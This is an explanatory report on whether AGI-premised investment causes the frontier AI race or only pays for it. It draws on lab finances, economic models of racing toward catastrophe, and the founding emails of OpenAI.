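# Whether investment premised on AGI causes the AI race or only pays for it

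## What would it mean for investment to cause an AI race?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known labs that began as startups. Google runs its lab, Google DeepMind, inside a much larger business. The labs' leaders talk openly about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a handful of these companies, partly betting that whoever builds AGI first will earn enormous returns.

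Some people who worry about the pace of AI blame investment premised on AGI. Others think founders' ambition and rivalry between states would produce a race anyway, and that investors only fund it. Both groups use "race" and "cause" loosely, and defining those words resolves part of their disagreement.

### What a lab buys, and who pays

Labs spend most of their money on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and about $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The smaller Chinese lab Z.ai spent an even larger share of its compute budget on research, with $183 million for research and $9 million for serving customers in the first half of 2025.

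OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. This is the part of the budget that most directly determines how fast a lab improves, but a lab can cut it without switching off a product, so it is vulnerable when money runs short.

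Customers cover some of these costs. Outside capital, meaning money from investors or lenders rather than a company's own revenue or a parent company's profits, covers the rest. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, less than half its spending. OpenAI's gap was wider, with reported 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Anthropic's gap has since nearly closed. Its share prospectus shows revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The prospectus also lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for future compute, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

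Venture and growth funds supply part of the outside capital. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, for example, led Anthropic's funding round of May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply more. All three invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, pay for its models and compete with it, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

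Lenders have become important too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a group led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loan. Broadcom, which benefits as more of these chips go into use, promised to cover much of the lenders' loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such promise and are repaid last. They asked for 8.5 percent interest, while the largest protected group accepted 5.75 percent. Another $15.2 billion of loans for data centres brings the total to nearly $50 billion. When Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, its run-rate revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) was under $9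 billion.

### How a small chance of AGI supports a high price

AGI-premised investment is money put into a lab at a valuation that makes sense only if AGI, or something close to it, arrives and the lab profits from it. The AGI premium is the part of that valuation that the lab's present business and ordinary growth cannot explain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's ordinary business is worth $200 billion. Suppose also that AGI would bring its owner $50 trillion in profits, that this lab has a 10 percent chance of being that owner, and that governments and competitors would leave investors a fifth of the profits. The bet on AGI is then worth 0.10 × 0.20 × $50 trillion, or $1 trillion, before discounting for the years until the profits arrive. An investor could pay $1.2 trillion for the whole company while believing the bet has a 90 percent chance of failing, and $1 trillion of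 that price would be AGI premium.

This only works if the market is close to winner-take-all, meaning that the first or best competitor gets nearly all the reward. If five labs reached AGI together and undercut one another's prices, most of the $50 trillion would go to their customers. The same assumption ties the company's value to its speed. In the example, each percentage point in its perceived chance of winning adds $100 billion to that value, and it can gain a point by pulling ahead or lose one by pausing.

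Investors' own descriptions fit this picture. *Frontier AI Labs*, an investment essay, treats a stake in a lab as a call option on AGI, because the buyer pays a known sum now for a claim on a very large payoff that may never come. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, Sergey multiplies five probabilities and gets about a 2 percent chance of a payoff. That includes a 20 percent chance that society would let investors keep enough of the gains; without that factor, the chance would be about 10 percent. He still expects the bet to make money on average if AGI is worth many times today's world economy, though he doubts that anyone should put much of their own money into it. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, wrote early in the year that the market "currently prices narrative and optionality", while its own score measures business fundamentals.

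Nobody can observe the premium directly. From the same price, an analyst will estimate a small premium if they expect the lab to become a very large but ordinary software company, and a huge one if they expect its growth to stall.

### Three margins of racing

A lab is racing if it develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would choose to if it had no rivals. A lab can develop AI quickly without racing. For example, a founder who believes that AGI will cure most diseases might work as fast as possible even with no competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar definition, the gap between the speed of competing labs and their speed under a common rule.

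A race can intensify if more labs compete, if each one develops faster, or if each one takes less care. Having more labs is not racing in itself, but it changes what each lab has to fear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual worry about care, a collective trap in which one company trims its safety work to gain time, the others match it, and all of them spend less on safety than they would like while nobody's position improves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reduces the trap to a repeated choice between safe and unsafe development. Competition can also make labs more careful about some risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead labs to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident but neglect research on rare catastrophes.

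Investment need not affect the number of labs, their speed and their caution in the same way. It could pay for a sixth lab without speeding up the other five. It could also make a lab both faster and more careful, since a company with more money can buy more chips and hire more safety researchers. "Investment causes the race" is therefore at least three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

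### Four ways money could act

Money can *enable* a lab to go faster when it already wants to but lacks the capital. The test is whether the lab would slow down if it lost that capital and could look for substitutes. Having raised money is weak evidence that it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic and $131 billion still on hand, and the unspent money has not paid for training any models. It may have sped Anthropic up indirectly, because suppliers are more willing to sign ten- or twenty-year contracts with a company that holds that much cash.

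Investors can *press* a lab to move faster than its managers would prefer. To test for this pressure, we can imagine that the lab has the same budget but its investors have no power to demand anything. If the lab would keep the same pace, its investors were not pressing it. Shareholders' formal power varies a good deal between companies. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other general shareholder matters. Informal power is harder to see. One reader of *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* gave the example of OpenAI's leadership crisis in 2023, when Microsoft had no formal control but could credibly offer to hire the whole staff.

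Investment can *attract* new labs to the race. High valuations show researchers and technology companies what a new lab might be worth, and some of them start one. This effect begins before they receive any investment, so a study of existing labs' budgets would miss it. To test for it, one would hold those budgets fixed, lower the price that investors will pay for the next lab, and count how many potential founders stay in their old jobs.

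Money can also merely follow the race, because investors pick labs that would race anyway. Funding and speed would then rise together although neither caused the other. The test is what the same labs would have done if the same investors had kept their money. But investors can make the field faster without changing any lab's plans. If they fund only the fast labs, the cautious ones close for lack of cash, and the remaining field is faster than the one founders set out to create. So money only follows the race if the cautious labs would have closed anyway and the fast ones had another way to pay for their work.

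### Cause, necessary condition and conduit

These counterfactual tests compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. We need to consider both whether labs would still race without the money and whether unhurried labs would start to race if they received it.

In this report, a cause passes the adding test because it gives labs a reason to race that they lacked. Pressure and attraction are causes in this sense. A necessary condition passes only the removing test. For example, no lab can train a model without electricity, but nobody thinks that labs race because of power stations. Capital that enables is often a necessary condition of this kind. A conduit carries a push that began somewhere else, and if someone blocks it, the push reaches labs another way. The distinction matters for policy because a government can try to slow the race by restricting a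 necessary condition, even one that did not start the race, but would achieve little by blocking a conduit.

The same sum of money can have any of these roles, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a lab spends 100 a year, of which 60 comes from customers and 40 from investors. It spends 42 on research compute, 28 on serving customers, and 30 on staff and everything else, which is roughly how Anthropic's spending was divided in 2025. Then the investors withdraw their 40.

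Without the investors' 40, the lab might get money from a cloud company or a bank instead. If the replacement is the full 40, the lab still spends 100, so the investors only paid for spending that would have happened anyway. If it is only 30, spending falls to 90, so the investors' money added 10. But if the bank lends only because it also expects AGI to repay the loan, the example shows that no *particular* investor matters and leaves open what would happen if everyone stopped making that bet at once.

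If nobody replaces the withdrawn capital, spending falls to 60. The lab has to keep spending 28 on its customers, since they provide the 60. That leaves 32 for research compute and staff, down from 72. If it keeps all its people, research compute drops from 42 to 2. The capital was therefore necessary for the old pace. Whether it was necessary for *racing* depends on how much the lab would have spent with no rivals, which isn't recorded in any accounts. If it would have spent 70, then 30 of the original 100 was racing, and the withdrawal has ended it. If it would have spent 100 anyway, it was never racing, and the withdrawal has only left it with less money.

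Or perhaps the lab raised its 40 only because a rival had raised 40. If this lab alone loses the money, it drops to 60 against the rival's 100, falls behind, and goes back to investors. An observer would conclude that the lab depends on outside capital. But if both lose the money, they are still level, at 60 each, and neither wants the 40 back. The extra 80 of spending needed both the rivalry, which gave the labs a reason to raise money, and the capital, which made the spending possible. If the rival is a division of a very profitable company, however, closing the capital markets leaves it at 100 and hurts only the independent lab. One lab's bad funding round is therefore weak evidence of what the whole industry would do with less money.

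Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, holds the "press" view. He said the labs' chief executives want to "disarm", but that if they did, investors would oust them and competitors would overtake them (Fortune, 2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is closer to "follow", since it traces the competition to leaders who believe that winning will decide humanity's fate. Epoch AI's account of lending far ahead of revenue supports "enable". Critics of the early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic fear that the money drew in more competitors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, acted on the idea of replacement. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and that the plan had failed.

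## Do economic models predict that more money makes a race faster?

In economists' models of patent races, several firms pay for research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. In Loury's model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), each firm decides only how much to invest at the start. A larger investment raises its chance of finishing in any given month, eventually with diminishing returns. Each firm invests until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected prize.

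A more valuable prize therefore makes every firm invest more. Adding a rival makes each firm invest less because its chance of winning falls, but the first invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it. New firms also enter as long as the race is profitable, so a more valuable prize supports more of them. The firms invest more than would be best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that a market can make research too fast.

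In Loury's model, firms race to make money. The model assumes that each firm has whatever sum it finds worthwhile to invest, so a lack of funding never holds it back.

### Racing when the winner can cause a disaster

The main worry about AI is that the winner's product might harm everyone, a danger that a patent race lacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this danger in its model of a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. All teams have the same "enmity", which is how much each minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

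Suppose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and enmity is 1. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as the speed that a firm's talent, money and other resources allow. On that reading, the effect of investment depends on who receives it. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster. If investment in the second team cuts that lead to 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent risk. If investment raises both teams' capability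 by the same amount, the risk stays at 40 percent.

Bova and colleagues also studied what happens if every firm promises to give away part of the prize. Losing then matters less to the firms, because the winner keeps less. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own success, enmity effectively halves, and a leader with a given lead takes twice as much care, up to complete safety.

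### What a month's delay costs a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, applies similar reasoning to three labs like today's. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It chooses its research share to maximise this payoff:

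payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

e^(−H) is the probability that no catastrophe happens during the takeoff period, where H is the hazard that builds up over that time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The lab reaches the end of the period in month T, and r is its monthly discount rate, so e^(−rT) shrinks the payoff more the later it arrives. B is the business that every surviving lab keeps, Π is the extra prize for the commercial winner, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

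Slower research gives safety researchers more time. With the model's numbers, a year of safety work cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. But the labs also spend longer at each dangerous level, which adds some risk back. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay, expressed as a percentage, the "value of a month".

In the model, a contest decides who gets the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

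This example of how a lab decides uses invented dollar figures in the same proportions as Gan's. Three labs are tied. Each has a business worth $100 billion and a one-in-three chance at a $300 billion prize, so each is worth $200 billion. A one-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of the lab's value. Arriving a month earlier also avoids a month of discounting, which is worth another 0.25 percent, so each month of speed is worth 2.75 percent of the lab's value.

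The lab should accept another month of delay only if this lowers its own risk of losing everything by at least as much. But it produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone achieves only a third of what all three would achieve by slowing together. The value of a month therefore has to reach 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will wait. The general formula for this hurdle is:

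Nr + κ(N−1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

The discount rate r is multiplied by N, the number of labs, because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard it could remove. The rest of the formula is the gain from taking the prize from N−1 rivals. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, discounting contributes 0.75 percent and the contest with rivals contributes 7.5 percent.

A rule that sets the same research share for every lab removes almost all of the disincentive to delay. No lab gains or loses a head start, and each benefits from the whole reduction in hazard. Discounting is the only remaining reason not to delay, so the labs would together accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent. The threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

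### How much of the speed comes from the prize

The racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they spend 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. They can finish with this small share because their compute doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times larger by the end. If the rule is allowed to delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

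The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first. If he first makes the prize a lottery that ignores arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much reason to slow down, whatever its reasons for hurrying.

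The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a hypothetical worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. He therefore set the size of the contest to cover whatever the other two forces leave unexplained, and didn't measure it in any market. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when he removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second, an average of 44 percent.

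If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, labs in the model that count only a third of the value they create would choose more than 50 percent research even with no prize for arriving early. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, though Gan's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. A lab's speed alone therefore doesn't show whether its leaders are hurrying because of the prize or because they think the danger is small.

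### What the model implies about money

Gan's model has no investors, so the conclusions about money here are inferences from his formulas. The most surprising is that the labs don't go faster when the ordinary business and the prize both double. Each lab is then worth $400 billion and a month's head start is worth $10 billion, which is still 2.5 percent of the lab's value. A catastrophe would also destroy twice as much, which exactly offsets the larger prize. In Loury's model a larger prize does speed up the race, because firms pay for research in dollars and the price of research doesn't rise with the prize. The labs in Gan's model already have their compute, so the only downside of going faster is a greater risk of catastrophe.

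The mix of value matters more than the amount. With equal labs, π is the fraction of each lab's value that depends on winning, or $100 billion out of $200 billion in the example. In the previous section's example, $1 trillion of a $1.2 trillion valuation was AGI premium. If all of that premium depended on beating the other labs, π would be 0.83 and the hurdle for three labs would rise to about 13 percent. But if investors expect every surviving lab to profit from AGI, the premium belongs in B, the business that losing labs also keep. In the $200 billion example, doubling B without changing Π would lower the hurdle from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent. So a high valuation gives a lab a reason to race only to the extent that it comes from investors expecting one winner.

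Gan tested some of these changes and found that they strongly affect the labs' speed. The table gives the results, with κ fixed at 0.075. Research can't exceed 95 percent because safety takes the other 5 percent.

| Change | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: three labs, π = 0.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
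| Four labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, π = 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Three labs, π = 0.75 | 12.0 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Investment that attracts a fourth lab therefore has a large effect, even if it doesn't change the first three labs' budgets. High valuations can speed up the race indirectly in this way. Doubling every prize doesn't change the pace of three existing labs, but someone may then pay to start another. This result assumes that adding a fourth lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may individually slow down as their number grows beyond three, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

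Investors could also change κ. If the leading lab can raise money more cheaply and buy compute before its rivals, a small lead becomes more valuable. Doubling κ pushes the labs to the 95 percent limit, and halving it stretches the takeoff to 29 months. But if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan expects a much smaller effect from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

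Taking money from a single lab would do little. If one lab cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound every lab. If a lab stopped its research because it lost its funding, the effect on its rivals would be about the same.

### What extra compute buys

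In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it. Research capacity also doubles every 12 months as the stock of chips grows, so an 18-month takeoff ends with 2.83 times the starting capacity. Total progress is proportional to the increase, which is 1.83 times the starting capacity. If every lab had twice as much compute and kept the same research share, it would work 1.41 times as fast, so the same progress would require an increase of only 1.29 times, which takes about 14.4 months. Doubling all the labs' compute would therefore shorten the race by about a fifth.

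But the labs can change their research share, and compute doesn't appear in the hurdle. With twice the compute, a lab can keep its old pace by using 25 percent of it for research. Its payoff depends on that pace, so it would go back to the 18-month schedule and give the spare compute to customers. If every lab lost half its compute, each would raise its research share from 50 to 95 percent and finish only about nine days late. If they lost three quarters, they would finish more than four months late, because they would have no more compute to take from customers.

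This is the least realistic part of the model, since its labs gain nothing from serving customers. Real labs need the revenue and may have little compute left to take from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that serving paying customers took up no more than 27 percent of its compute spending. A lab in that position would have to slow down much sooner if it lost its funding. The model's useful prediction is that money sets the pace only when compute is too scarce for a lab to do the research it wants, and that the rewards and the danger set it when compute is plentiful.

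### Racing when development costs nothing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes the cost of development. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

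The outcome depends on the risk of disaster when both firms race. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the outcome changes at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is low, below 0.5 here, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the safety line can't sustain permanent pacing. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever earns at least what it would earn if both raced, and at low hazard that is more than it would earn by pacing.

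At intermediate hazard, between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead races because it expects its rival to race. Against a rival that always races, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races and 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to catch up before racing.

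When the hazard is high (above 1), both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even if its rival never slows down, the leader gains by keeping to the safety line for a while, because avoiding the danger is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

Development is free in this model, so no firm needs an investor, yet firms race when the hazard is low and may race when it is intermediate. A race therefore doesn't require outside capital in principle, but the model doesn't show that real labs could race without it, because they have to pay for development.

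As in Gan's model, multiplying all profits by the same number changes nothing, but making profits grow more steeply with capability can make racing an equilibrium. At a constant hazard of 1.2, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not when α is 2. Raising α to 3 moves the boundaries to 1 and 1.5, so racing becomes an equilibrium too. Investors could have the same effect by rewarding each gain in capability more generously. At intermediate hazard, a large funding round might also matter if it convinced a rival that the lab intended to race.

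Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's rival can't see its new models until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. At low hazard, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay. At intermediate hazard they can if the delay is short enough, and at high hazard they can with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

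Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that knowing one another's capabilities makes teams less safe. Teams in their model choose only once, so the leader uses the information only to work out how little safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can answer a breach by racing, and that threat sustains pacing.

Cheaper capital, which roughly means a lower discount rate for a company, also has different effects across these models. A lower rate makes Loury's firms invest more because they pay now for a prize that comes later. It makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more willing to pace because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race. In Gan's model, even a discount rate of zero would only lower the hurdle from about 8.3 to 7.5 percent.

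### When resources are scarce

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to giving labs a budget. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed and the risk rises. If each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average, which is the clearest prediction among the models that more money makes a race faster.

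More resources don't always make the race more dangerous, though. When few enough firms compete, each expects AGI to do it more good than harm, and additional resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

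The firms in these models start with their resources, whereas a real lab has to persuade someone to provide them. None of the models includes an investor who decides which labs to fund, withdraws support from a slow one or replaces its managers. The models can show how labs would respond to a larger budget or a different prize, but not whether investors cause those changes. They also include little about founders' ambitions. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Founders who believe that no rival can be trusted with AGI have a different motive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these founders' teams have high enmity and will give up safety to win even if winning earns no money.

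## Would the labs race without outside investors?

The people who started OpenAI in 2015 felt this way about Google. A lawsuit made their dated emails public, so we can check whether they meant to compete before anyone offered them money. Anthropic's founders have also explained their motives, though mostly in later interviews. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek provide a different kind of evidence, since for years they hardly needed outside investors.

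### Ambition before money

DeepMind is the oldest of these labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general AI. They had no serious competitor then, so rivalry can't explain why they started. Private investors, including Tallinn, funded the small research company until a much richer owner took over. Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. After the purchase, other people in the field began to fear Google.

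On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit. A month later he proposed a team of seven to ten people who would try to create the first general AI, with pay that didn't depend on what they built. These messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and of emails that OpenAI published.

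Altman had no money for the project yet. In October 2015 he suggested that Musk commit $100 million, according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November, responding to a draft announcement, Musk wrote that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give. The rivalry therefore came before the money and influenced the sum OpenAI announced. The non-profit eventually raised much less, with under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

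The founders were soon competing for staff as well. Just before the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole founding team large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one member of the team about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. People who accept so much less probably aren't there mainly for the money. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to spend whatever it took on talent, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

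Musk was a donor with no shares in the non-profit, but he still pressed it to go faster. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Altman told him the budget would have to rise, partly because of how fast Musk wanted to grow. Field reports that in December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that the non-profit structure might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high". So a funder can press a lab without expecting a profit, although Musk also thought a company with owners would move faster.

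### How the bill grew

At first, OpenAI's founders didn't think they needed much capital. In early 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that big computing clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to use hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training), while he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had around 100,000 and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000.

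The next step was still cheap. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs, which he thought would cost $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. But he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially after that. The founders' estimates of what OpenAI needed rose as follows:

| Date | Who | Estimate or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Altman | A $100 million commitment to start |
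| November 2015 | Musk | A $1 billion commitment, to look credible |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion of hardware to reach AGI |
| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | $200 million to $1 billion in a first funding round |
| November 2017 | Brockman | At most $150 million for 2018, and $10 billion eventually |
| December 2018 | Musk | Billions of dollars every year |
| October 2020 | Altman | "Many billions" to compete with DeepMind |

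In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, explained to him why OpenAI's donors couldn't keep up. He put DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since grown to about $500 million a year. Those 2016 expenses were a little over 1 percent of the roughly $20 billion profit that Alphabet, Google's parent company, made that year. OpenAI took in about $33 million in 2017. Karpathy thought that becoming a for-profit company would attract a lot of investment, but that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. He suggested attaching it to Tesla, which could pay for the research by selling self-driving cars.

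OpenAI's leaders refused to join Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering next to Google unless it changed dramatically. He said even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment while the non-profit kept control. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own any profit beyond that. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for compute and staff. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what the non-profit had raised from donors. Fortune (2019) noted that the non-profit had been at a disadvantage because corporate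 labs often belong to companies with large cloud businesses and don't pay market rates for computing.

At OpenAI, the intention to compete came almost four years before the investors. A shortage of money may not have been slowing the lab when it turned to them. In notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. Both men had reasons to sound confident, since Brockman was considering how to manage without Musk, and Altman was writing to someone who had just left because he thought OpenAI was too poor to compete. But if they were right, OpenAI raised money for the race its founders expected rather than for work already waiting for funds.

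The investment first changed the scale of OpenAI's work. In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian 2019). The investment also changed how OpenAI earned money. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised to focus exclusively on developing new technology, with no commercial products, and left the question of how to pay investors until after it had built safe AGI. By 2020 it was selling access to its language model GPT-3 and had given Microsoft a copy to use in Microsoft's products.

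OpenAI came under pressure to drop its limit on investors' profits when it needed more capital. By the end of 2024 it described its structure as a disadvantage in a competitive market and proposed to change it, partly to satisfy potential investors, according to Fortune (2024). The limit matters most to investors who are paying for a small chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose someone invests $10 billion with a hypothetical cap of 20 times their money. If AGI makes their stake worth $1 trillion, they receive only $200 billion, so they should pay a much smaller premium for the chance of AGI than an investor with no cap.

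### What kind of ambition?

The emails fit the argument that ambition and fear came first, but the founders had several ambitions. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They worried that Hassabis could create one, and that Musk could too, because he was asking for control of the new company. They admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions, and so hadn't objected to Musk's terms. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive.

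The prospect of valuable shares therefore influenced founders before any investor had bought one. This is a weak form of the attraction described in section 1. It doesn't explain why the founders started OpenAI, since they began with a non-profit, but it may help explain why some of them preferred a company two years later. In January 2018 Brockman reported that potential backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", so founders who wanted billions had an obvious reason to offer shares, whatever they wanted the money for.

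The emails were also written to persuade. In 2015 Altman was trying to win over Musk, who was very rich and already afraid of DeepMind, so Altman had good reason to emphasise Google even if he cared more about something else. Musk was rallying recruits. Both sides in the lawsuit then chose which documents to publish and how much context to include. For example, Musk's lawyers quoted a few words from Brockman's private notes, and OpenAI responded with longer extracts that made Brockman look better. No court has settled what the motives were, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported.

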